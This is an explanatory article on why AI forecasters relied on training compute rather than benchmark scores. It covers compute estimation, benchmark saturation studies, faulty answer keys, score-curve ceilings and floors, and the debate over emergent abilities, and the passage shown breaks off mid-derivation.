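# Why forecasters distrusted benchmarks as long-run measures of AI progress

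## Two ways to chart AI progress: test scores and training compute

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) usually rest on either benchmark scores or training compute. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. Several of the best-known attempts between 2018 and 2022 to look decades ahead used compute, even though scores measure what a model can do and compute measures only one of the inputs used to make it. The forecasters gave some of their reasons at the time, and other people supplied the rest later.

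### How a benchmark produces a score

ImageNet, a benchmark for image recognition, is a simple example. Its designers gathered photographs from the internet and had people label each one. Each task is one photograph, say of a tabby cat. The program receives the photograph without its label and picks one of 1,000 categories, and a grading script checks the pick against the human label. The score is the share of correct picks, so a program that labels 30,000 of 50,000 photographs correctly scores 60 percent.

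Other benchmarks use the same format with different tasks. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real bug report from a software project, then runs the project's tests on the model's proposed fix. A benchmark score depends on the choice of tasks as well as the program. The same program would have scored lower on ImageNet if the photographs had been blurrier, and nobody can tell from the scores alone whether 60 percent on ImageNet is harder to achieve than 60 percent on an algebra test.

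### Estimating training compute

A neural network is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means running examples through the formula, comparing the output with the desired output, and adjusting the parameters to shrink the difference. These steps consist of multiplying and adding floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store decimals. Each multiplication or addition is one FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOPs. It is a quantity, not a speed; Heim (2021), in *Transformative AI and Compute*, compares it to a distance, which takes more or less time depending on the vehicle. By convention, the count covers only the final training run. Developers also make many trial runs, so the total compute used to develop a model can be much higher.

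Most publications do not give the figure, so outsiders have to estimate it. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez set out two ways of doing so in *AI and Compute*, a 2018 analysis from the AI developer OpenAI. Their example was AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that opened the modern period of AI. If the design of the network is public, an analyst can count the operations:

1.2 million images × 90 passes through the data × 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image × 2 × 3

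The factor of 2 is there because a multiply-add is two operations. The factor of 3 covers the forward pass, which produces an answer, and the backward pass, which takes more computation and works out how to adjust the parameters. OpenAI puts the total at about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10^15 operations a second, about 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

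The other method needs only the hardware and the training time. AlexNet's developers reported that training took five to six days on two graphics chips, each with a peak speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so OpenAI assumed that they ran at a third of their peak:

2 chips × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33

That gives 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, 7 percent above the direct count. (The inputs as printed are rounded, and multiply out to 0.0056 and 0.0057.)

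AlexNet is the most flattering example. OpenAI worked out both figures for four other systems too, and there the gap is wider:

| System | Counting operations | Chip time | Chip time ÷ count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 0.0054 | 0.0058 | 1.07 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 | 1.09 |
| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 | 1.22 |
| DeepSpeech2 (speech) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Neural Architecture Search (network design) | 22 | 31 | 1.41 |

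Even the worst mismatch is well within the factor of two to three that Amodei and Hernandez were aiming for. An error of that size would make a benchmark score useless, but it hardly matters on their chart, because compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 Go-playing program at the top. The points for systems from before 2012 are less reliable, since OpenAI aimed only to get their order of magnitude right.

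### What a forecast over ten years needs

Someone choosing between two models this month can use almost any test on which they differ. A measure used to forecast AI progress over ten years or more has to meet stricter requirements. It has to cover the whole range of systems, from the weak ones at the start of the record to the strong ones at the end of the forecast. It has to keep the same unit throughout, so that a one-step increase in 1995 means the same as one in 2025. It should be hard for developers to raise the number without improving what it represents. It also has to track something people care about, such as whether AI can do paid work.

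Training compute can be compared across a very wide range of systems in a single unit. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) plots more than 120 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. Its trend lines run from about 3 × 10^4 to about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, more than nineteen orders of magnitude. No benchmark covers a comparable range. Even the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score per model that the research group Epoch AI estimates from 59 benchmarks, uses benchmark data only from 2023 onward.

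Compute meets the other two requirements less easily. A developer can buy a great deal of it and waste it, and Amodei and Hernandez themselves warned that massive compute sometimes only exposes the shortcomings of current algorithms. They also listed important results that needed very little compute, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind later language models such as GPT-3. By their figures, training the transformer took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 1/20,000 of what AlphaGo Zero used, so it would not have appeared on a chart of record-setting training runs.

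Critics of benchmarks make five complaints, and each is a failure on one or more of the same requirements:

- Benchmarks saturate, often within a few years: the best models' scores crowd near the top, and the test can no longer tell those models apart.
- Test questions, or close copies of them, end up in the training data (this is called contamination), so that a high score may partly reflect memory.
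- Different benchmarks share no common scale, so a forecaster cannot join an old test to a new one and draw a single line through both.
- Any one test works only over a limited band of ability, because very weak models all score near the bottom (a floor effect) and very strong ones all score near the top (a ceiling effect).
- Scores are a poor guide to economic effects.

The last of these is still a concern. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported on six models that the group had tested on its own real work tasks. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees, not even the two models at the top of its capabilities index.

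### What the advocates of compute wrote

Amodei and Hernandez named three drivers of AI progress: better algorithms, data and compute. They wrote that the first two are difficult to track, but compute is "unusually quantifiable". They measured the compute used to train each model, rather than the speed of a chip or the size of a data center, because they thought it was most likely to correlate with the power of the best models. They estimated that compute in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, but later datasets did not support that rate.

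Other writers made much the same case over the next four years. Heim called compute probably the easiest input to AI progress to put reasonable numbers on, because it varies along roughly one dimension, while data and algorithms can vary in many ways. Sevilla and colleagues treated compute as a "quantifiable proxy" for progress in machine learning. They reasoned that the questions people ask, such as which jobs AI will automate, depend on many factors, but that compute was the one factor influencing all of these questions and had grown remarkably steadily. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2022, argued that compute has a standard unit, the FLOP, while data and algorithms have none.

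These arguments are mainly about how easy compute is to measure. That makes the points on a chart trustworthy, but to predict progress from them, a forecaster also has to believe that more compute reliably yields more capable models. The same writers offered some support for this belief. Ho pointed out that many successful methods had been around for decades and became competitive only once researchers had enough compute to run them. Heim cited a 2016 survey that asked AI researchers to imagine that hardware costs had fallen by a factor of 5 over the previous decade instead of 20. The median answer was that half the progress in AI capabilities would not have happened. This is expert opinion about a hypothetical, so it is only weak evidence.

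Ho also pointed out that compute had grown by a factor of about 10 billion since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had grown by a factor of only 44 since 2012. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. Even the case for compute relied on a benchmark, because, as Heim explains, OpenAI researchers got the figure of 44 by measuring how much less compute newer methods needed to match AlexNet's performance on ImageNet.

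### Cotra's report and the missing axis

The most influential forecast of this kind came from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It concerned transformative AI, which she defined as AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times faster. No one can chart progress toward that directly, so she asked when a developer could afford the compute to train a model with that effect. She told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that this was a proxy, chosen because it is "something concrete that we can get a median for".

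Forecasting from training compute still requires an estimate of how much compute transformative AI would need. Cotra based hers mostly on analogies with the human brain and evolution, and she told Filan that it spans about 22 orders of magnitude. That range is wider than the whole historical record that Sevilla and colleagues plotted. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky still considered her method the best available in 2021, though he granted that it had little history behind it. The method's central date of about 2050 now looks too late, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective from Astral Codex Ten.

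In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) explicitly defended computation as a unit by comparing it with parameter count. She wrote that computation feels more "fundamental" because it is more comparable across model designs and across the whole spectrum from classical programming to machine learning. The passage concerns the computation a model performs while it runs and does not discuss test scores, so it does not show that she rejected benchmarks after weighing them against compute.

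Elsewhere in the report, she considered extrapolating progress directly, using a hypothetical chart with "AI impressiveness" on the vertical axis. But experts disagreed about where to place existing systems on it. Some told her that AI could essentially see as well as humans and beat them at almost every strategy game, and they expected transformative AI within a decade or two. Others thought AI needed far more data than a person does and could not apply what it learned in slightly different settings, and they expected that transformative AI would first require several major breakthroughs.

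So forecasters of the time did make the complaint about a common scale, though more about impressiveness in general than about any particular benchmark. They also described a version of the floor effect. By 2021, some worried that AI might progress through the abilities of insects, mice and monkeys, and match a ten-year-old at school only shortly before it could do science. A chart of exam results would then stay flat until almost the end. There was some reason to doubt that machines would gain abilities in the order humans do, since a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, long before any program could reliably tell photographs of dogs from photographs of cats. The complaint about economic effects was implicit in Cotra's choice of target, since no benchmark score converts into economic growth. Compute doesn't either, which is why she needed the brain as a reference point.

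Saturation and contamination are no significant part of these arguments for compute. Researchers who build and audit tests developed those complaints, and much of the supporting evidence came later. Citing all five complaints as the reason forecasters turned to compute in 2018 or 2020 oversimplifies the history.

Some readers of Cotra's work dismissed extrapolated performance outright. One reader, in a review beneath her post *Draft report on AI timelines*, compared her framework to a proper climate model and ranked extrapolating AI performance over time among the "lower-tier methods", along with forecasting the climate from past temperatures alone. This is an objection to extending a trend without modeling what drives it, so it applies equally to extrapolating training compute without such a model.

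Not all forecasters distrusted benchmarks. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Lukas Finnveden (2020) used the benchmark results of eight language models of different sizes to project the scores of larger ones, and Finnveden (2023) lists two follow-up posts that checked the projections against newer models. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores in 2021. Those forecasts ran only to 2025, though, and a single test is much more likely to stay informative for four years than for thirty.

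## Leaderboard histories: how quickly benchmarks saturate

Even four years is longer than many benchmarks last. Epoch AI puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years. Three studies published between 2021 and 2026 checked this more systematically by collecting reported results on many benchmarks and tracking the best scores.

### The first surveys

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) charted progress on popular benchmarks, with the first result on each set at minus one and human performance at zero. Models took decades to reach the human level on older tests and only a few years on newer ones. GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, saturated within a year, for example, although its designers thought that solving it was beyond the methods of the time. By 2021, models also topped the leaderboard for its successor, SuperGLUE. A benchmark is not necessarily saturated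 once models pass the human level, since they can still improve and differ from each other beyond it.

Kiela and colleagues proposed a benchmark that changes with the models. People write questions meant to fool the best current model, other people check that the questions are fair, developers train a stronger model, and the next round begins. This made the tests harder. When asked whether one sentence follows from another, models that scored above 90 percent on older tests scored no higher than 50 percent on the later rounds of a test built this way.

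A test that keeps changing gives forecasters no trend line. Kiela and colleagues thought this was probably the main obstacle to adopting such tests, but replied that researchers already accept that scores from the 2014 and 2016 editions of a translation test are not comparable. A changing test can still rank this year's models, but it doesn't help anyone compare them with models from ten years ago.

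Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, covered far more ground. They took 3,765 benchmarks for images and language from Papers With Code, a public repository of results. Only about half had results from three or more dates, so most of the rest never became a series at all. For the 654 benchmarks with enough data, they sorted 1,079 curves of record scores by shape (some benchmarks have more than one metric):

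| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then flat | 378 | 35% |
| Flat, then a sudden jump | 241 | 22% |

A flat curve can mean that the test has reached its ceiling, that methods have stopped improving, or that researchers have lost interest in the test. The shape alone doesn't show which, so the 378 flattened curves are not all cases of saturation. The 241 late jumps are a separate problem for forecasters, because anyone who had extrapolated the flat part of those curves would have predicted little or no progress just before a large improvement.

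### A saturation index for 60 benchmarks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study so far. It analyzes 60 text-only benchmarks for language models, most of which appear in developers' own reports or in highly cited papers, using 14 properties related to saturation. It counts a benchmark as saturated only if the top models' scores are both indistinguishable and near the ceiling, whatever humans score on it.

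Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the amount of noise in the scores:

S = exp(−R²)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m ]

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two models' scores as fractions, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. SE is roughly how much the gap would vary by chance with a different sample of questions. When the gap is small compared with SE, R is close to 0 and S is close to 1. Akhtar and colleagues class an S of 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high.

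The number m is an adjusted test size. Normally it would be the number of questions, n, but Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of n. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. If m were equal to n, the largest tests would have tiny standard errors, and the index would almost always class them as unsaturated.

Suppose the best model scores 92 percent on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 90 percent. The adjusted size is 100, so the standard error is √(0.0736/100 + 0.09/100), or about 0.040. Dividing the 0.02 gap between the scores by the unrounded standard error gives an R of about 0.49. S is then about 0.78, which is high saturation.

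Without the adjustment, the formula would use all 10,000 questions, making R about 4.9 and S practically zero, the lowest class. A two-point gap on a test that large is statistically significant by ordinary standards. Akhtar and colleagues checked how much their choice mattered across all 60 benchmarks. The ranking from most to least saturated stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same class out of five. The index is therefore reasonably good for ordering benchmarks, but any count of how many are saturated depends heavily on the adjustment.

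With that caveat, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. Five examples from the paper cover most of the range:

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | R | S | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.99 | Very high |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.92 | Very high |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.51 | 0.77 | High |
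| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.78 | 0.55 | Moderate |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 1.23 | 0.22 | Low |

The first two rows look alike but describe different situations. On MATH-500, a set of math problems, the top five models all scored between 98.2 and 99.2 percent, leaving almost no room to improve. On LiveBench, which its maintainers update regularly to keep leaked questions out, the top models all scored around 79 percent. Akhtar and colleagues call this second case stagnation rather than saturation, because a better kind of model might still score well above the others. Scores can also level off below the maximum because the test itself is faulty, as OpenAI concluded about SWE-bench Verified.

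The index can't distinguish the two cases. Nobody knows the true ceiling of most benchmarks, so Akhtar and colleagues used the best score so far instead, which puts the leading model at the ceiling by definition. The late jumps that Ott and colleagues found show how far below the true ceiling the best score can be, so some of the 29 benchmarks may still have plenty of room for improvement.

### What predicted saturation

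When Akhtar and colleagues analyzed the properties together, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. On its own, age had a modest effect that was not statistically significant: about 43 percent of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55 percent of those more than five years old. The first figure matters more for forecasting, because it means a large share of new tests lost most of their use for evaluating frontier models within two years.

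Larger tests were less saturated. This follows partly from the formula, since more questions reduce the standard error, which lowers S even if the gap between models stays the same. The result is still useful to test designers, because a larger test can detect smaller differences.

Benchmarks written by experts saturated more slowly than others of similar age. Two examples are ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks. But the crowdsourced benchmarks in the sample were older on average, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to expert authorship.

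Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference to saturation. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that a benchmark can saturate without any leak as developers keep working toward the same kind of question. Using open-ended answers instead of multiple choice did not reduce saturation either. Frequently cited benchmarks were more saturated, but the link was no longer significant after controlling for age.

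### From MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam

The usual response to saturation is to write a harder test. This has happened twice with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam published in 2020 on subjects from history to genetics. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that random guessing gets 25 percent, while GPT-2, an older model, got 32.4 percent and GPT-3, the best at the time, got 43.9. GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored less than four points higher in 2025, at 90.2 percent. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93 percent. AI companies have mostly stopped reporting MMLU scores.

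Researchers released MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, in 2024, and it has already saturated too. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, now lists it among 14 "legacy" evaluations on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, along with MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench.

Humanity's Last Exam followed in early 2025, with MMLU's lead author among its creators. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions at graduate level or above. The organizers tried each question on leading models and rejected it if a model got it right (University of Sydney, 2026), so the first scores were bound to be low. GPT-4o got 2.7 percent, and o1, then OpenAI's most powerful model, got 8 percent. Scores then rose quickly. Lee reports 13.4 percent for o3-mini in early 2025 and 44.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 in April 2026. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam*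 leaderboard with 55.5 percent.

Two months later, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the exam from its main index and replaced it with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. So a series can end well before the top score gets near 100 percent. Only four of the nine tests in the new index carried over from the previous one, and the other five were new or revised.

### The tests for 2036 do not exist yet

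To predict from benchmark scores what AI will be able to do in 2036, forecasters would need a test that still separates the best models then. If progress continues, that test will have to be far too hard for today's models. Probably nobody has written it, so there are no past scores to extrapolate. By extending the trend on an existing test, they can at best estimate when that test will saturate.

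Math benchmarks can stop being useful quickly. According to Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 92 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, in March 2023. The same model scores 1 percent on a mock high-school competition from 2024 and 2025. By August 2025, GPT-5 scored 91 percent on the mock competition, but only 27 percent on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a much harder benchmark. About a year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 98 percent on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath.

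It took three tests to follow about three and a half years of progress, and the second and third did not exist when GPT-4 came out in March 2023. A forecaster tracking GSM8K at that time could measure at most eight more points of improvement. Researchers could later run GPT-4 on the newer tests to fill in the missing scores, but those scores were not available to forecasters when GPT-4 was released.

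Writing much harder tests early would help only a little, because a test that every current model fails shows no trend either (the floor effect), and hard tests are expensive to build. METR, an evaluation group in Berkeley, measures AI by the length of the software tasks it can complete, where length is the time a human programmer takes. Its tasks ranged from a few seconds of work to about 30 hours, a much wider range than most benchmarks cover. Even so, Lee judged in April 2026 that the suite was close to saturating. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could handle tasks of about 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because too few tasks were hard enough to show where the model failed. Lee calculated that timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, assuming METR could find a willing programmer.

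Statisticians can also join overlapping tests into one long series, which gives forecasters a past trend to work with. The argument about missing tests applies most directly to forecasts based on one or a few benchmarks.

### What a saturated test can still tell a forecaster

If the best models get nearly everything right on a valid test of some skill, they have mastered that skill, so saturation is not always a failure of measurement. Akhtar and colleagues make this point and describe saturation as neutral. A forecaster can use the date on which AI mastered a task, even if the test is no longer useful for ranking models.

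A high score shows that a model has a skill only if the test measures that skill. Kiela and colleagues' results give one reason to doubt that it does, since their models did well on the standard tests but failed on questions that people had written to be difficult. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper from Google DeepMind, adds to that doubt with 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four closely related versions. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to succeed consistently across related versions.

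Some of that drop is arithmetic. A model with a 3 percent chance of error on each of four independent questions gets all four right only 88.5 percent of the time. This still limits the model's usefulness for work with many steps. The last few points on a saturated test can therefore matter a lot. Going from 97 to 99.7 percent cuts errors by a factor of ten, though the improvement looks small on a chart.

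Researchers may also be able to learn more from old tests. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, used transcripts, the records of how a model worked through each question. The researchers used models from one half-year as a reference group and tried to predict the ability of models from the next. They counted a question as saturated if the three best reference models all answered it correctly. They then had a language model compare pairs of transcripts with correct answers to those questions, and checked the resulting predictions against the new models' results on harder questions.

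This worked fairly well for 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026. The mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. That baseline was easy to beat because it gave every new model the average ability of the older ones, which amounted to assuming no progress in six months. Among individual subjects, the improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity.

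The method did much worse in early 2025, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, entered the comparison. In mathematics, the judge badly underestimated the five reasoning models, producing an error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for the three others. The method could keep a benchmark useful for somewhat longer, but a forecast over ten years or more has to allow for several changes as large as the arrival of reasoning models.

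### Compute has no maximum score

Training compute does not saturate. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page describes a database of more than 3,700 models from 1950 to the present, while MMLU, one of the best-known language benchmarks, was useful at the frontier for about four years. A forecaster today can predict the compute used in the largest training run of 2036, and the figure will mean the same thing then, even if that run is thousands of times larger than any so far.

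Shortages of money, chips or electricity could slow the growth of compute, but a compute chart would then show a real change in the quantity it measures, whereas a benchmark curve can flatten while models keep improving. The drawback of tracking compute is that it can't show that AI has mastered any task.

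## Measurement theory: ceilings, floors and the missing common unit

Exam designers use a standard formula that describes a test's ceiling and floor and shows how narrow a range of ability a single test can measure.

### The score curve

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and a is the slope, which sets how fast the score rises as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. The score follows an S-shaped curve as capability increases, flat at first, then steep, then flat again. Epoch AI builds its capabilities index by fitting these curves to dozens of tests.

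With a slope of 1, the effect of one extra unit of capability depends heavily on where the model starts:

| Part of the curve | C − D | Score | Extra correct answers out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the bottom | −5 to −4 | 0.7% to 1.8% | 6 |
| Middle | 0 to 1 | 50% to 73% | 116 |
| Near the top | 4 to 5 | 98.2% to 99.3% | 6 |

On a test of 500 questions, the standard error of the gap between the two models is about 3 points in the middle of the curve, so a gap of 23 points is plainly real. At either end, the standard error is about 0.7 points. The gap of 1.1 points is only 1.6 standard errors, short of the 1.96 needed at the 95 percent level. (Comparing the two models question by question might be somewhat more sensitive.)

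A longer test helps, but the number of questions needed rises steeply with each unit of capability. Detecting the step from 98.2 to 99.3 percent would take about 730 questions, the next unit about 2,000, and the one after that about 5,300.

Test designers can also change the slope, but a steeper test, which is better at separating two similar models, has a narrower useful range. Scores between 10 and 90 percent cover 4.4 units of capability with a slope of 1 but only 2.2 with a slope of 2, so models pass through the steeper test's useful range in half the time.

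### Guessing and wrong answer keys

Many tests don't really run from 0 to 100 percent. The formula can allow for that with a lower limit g and an upper limit u:

score = g + (u − g) / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing gets about 25 percent by guessing, so g is 0.25. Guessing reduces the range of scores by a quarter, but the random variation it adds is a bigger problem. The step near the bottom of the curve shrinks from 1.1 points to 0.8, while the standard error on 500 questions grows from 0.7 points to 2.8. Detecting that step would take more than 20,000 questions instead of 730.

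The upper limit drops below 100 percent when the answer key is wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimated MMLU's error rate at about 6.5 percent, after 14 experts checked 100 questions from each of the test's 57 subjects. The errors were very unevenly spread, and in virology 57 percent of the sampled questions were faulty. Leading models of the time scored about 60 percent on the virology sample but about 90 percent on its sound questions alone, so the original scores made virology look like a weak subject for them.

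Humanity's Last Exam is newer and has worse problems. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed only 668 of the exam's 2,500 questions as written, revised another 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, so not every revised question had a wrong answer. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had been faulty. Such errors were likely because the exam excluded questions that leading models could answer, and a model that correctly answers a question with a wrong key appears to have failed.

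Faulty grading can have the same effect. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six physics tests. On one problem, the automatic grader gave a model no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6), although this equals the answer in the key, √6P/18. On CritPt, a set of advanced problems, GPT-5.6-Sol had a published score of 32.3 percent on 70 problems. The auditors worked out their own solutions to 56 of these and graded the model again, without changing the problems. It scored 82.6 percent.

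Their result for the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam is weaker evidence. The model's score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent, but the auditors checked only questions it had failed on every attempt in an earlier run, and the set shrank from 202 questions to 116. If the model had got all 86 dropped questions wrong, removing them would by itself have raised its score to about 82 percent. Any faulty questions on which the model happened to match the answer key would have stayed in the set.

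Still, these audits make it harder to extrapolate scores. A top score of 32 or 47 percent may be close to the highest achievable score, even though it seems to leave plenty of room for improvement.

### The floor and the dispute over sudden abilities

When scores are near the bottom of a benchmark's scale, a forecaster may see no progress and conclude that there is none. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which this would have been a mistake in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less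 did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better.

The most instructive case is Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was to blame, and suggested a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, using about eight times as much compute. A forecaster in 2020 would have seen no progress on the test and had a plausible reason to expect none.

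Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose that a sum has a five-digit answer and that a model gets each digit right with probability p. If the digits are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is p^5:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Expected wrong digits | Chance of a fully correct answer |
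|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.1% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 16.8% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59.0% |

The model improves by the same amount at each step, and the number of wrong digits falls steadily. But under all-or-nothing scoring, the first step adds 3 points and the last adds 42. On a test of 100 questions, the weakest model would most likely score zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on real outputs from the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the sudden improvement in multiplication and addition became gradual. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92 percent of the abilities other researchers had labeled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

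Later work supports part of this explanation. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object that counting wrong digits is a poor measure of arithmetic. A model that answers 2,724 instead of 9,724 has one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They also point out that the graph with the extra questions has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10 percent to nearly 100 percent look gentle. Wei and colleagues had already found jumps on a few tasks, including French-to-English translation, using scores that give partial credit.

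Some thresholds are real. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers, however the task is scored. But Berti and colleagues cite Sun and Wang's analysis of thousands of models on twelve common benchmarks, which found no sharp transition on any of them, but averaging over so many different models could obscure a jump within one family. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of score explains some, but not all, of the reported jumps.

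*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the evidence on both sides. Developers usually train one model of each size, but training involves random choices, so a second run can turn out differently. Zhao and colleagues took a small language model, reset its last layers at random and retrained it 80 times on the same mix of text. When a tenth of that mix was MMLU training questions, the runs fell into two groups. One group scored near zero on MMLU because the models hadn't learned to answer in multiple-choice format, while the other scored at least 25 percent, the level expected from guessing. A model three times larger scored about that level or higher in every run.

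The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous score. In related experiments on small models trained from scratch, the chance of landing in the better group mostly rose smoothly with size. So a model either learns the skill in a given training run or doesn't, and a chart with one model per size can show a jump or a steady climb depending on luck. Zhao and colleagues haven't shown that this happens with frontier models, whose training runs nobody can afford to repeat 80 times.

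Both sides agree that ordinary accuracy can stay near the floor while a model improves, so the dispute matters less to forecasters than it might seem. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) likewise found that scores are hard to predict until models have made some progress above the floor. A finer score can give earlier warning, but it doesn't necessarily show when accuracy will rise. On six tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the probability models gave to the correct answer improved while accuracy was still flat, but they couldn't use it to predict where accuracy would jump.

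*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies one reason that accuracy on multiple-choice tests is hard to predict. A model picks the option to which it assigns the highest probability, so its accuracy also depends on how much probability it assigns to the wrong options, and that changes with scale too. Partial credit may not measure what the forecaster cares about anyway, such as whether a model can produce an invoice with no wrong digits.

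### What a score can say about the size of an improvement

Suppose that an audited test has no floor or ceiling in the range that matters. Its scores still might not show how much better one model is than another. Measurement theory distinguishes three kinds of scale:

- An ordinal scale gives only the order, like finishing positions in a race.
- An interval scale also has equal steps. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase as going from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.
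- A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense, as it does for length.

A benchmark score is on a ratio scale as a count of correct answers, but Gregory Lewis, writing in 2026 as a contractor for the research group Forethought, argued that it is only ordinal as a measure of ability. If one student gets six questions out of ten right and another gets four, the first is probably better at math, but nobody would conclude that she is 50 percent better. Lewis objected that people do something similar when they say AI progress is accelerating or slowing, because they are comparing the sizes of improvements, which an ordinal scale doesn't measure.

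The score curve shows how this can go wrong. Take five models released a year apart, each one unit more capable than the last, and give them two tests whose difficulties are four units apart:

| Year | Easier test | Gain | Harder test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | | 1.8% | |
| 2 | 73.1% | 23.1 | 4.7% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 88.1% | 15.0 | 11.9% | 7.2 |
| 4 | 95.3% | 7.2 | 26.9% | 15.0 |
| 5 | 98.2% | 2.9 | 50.0% | 23.1 |

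Progress seems to be slowing on the easier test and accelerating on the harder one, though the models are the same.

The obvious repair is to convert the scores into units of C, which rise by exactly one a year. But those units come from the formula. Define K as exp(C) and J as exp(D), and with a slope of 1 the same curve becomes

score = K / (K + J)

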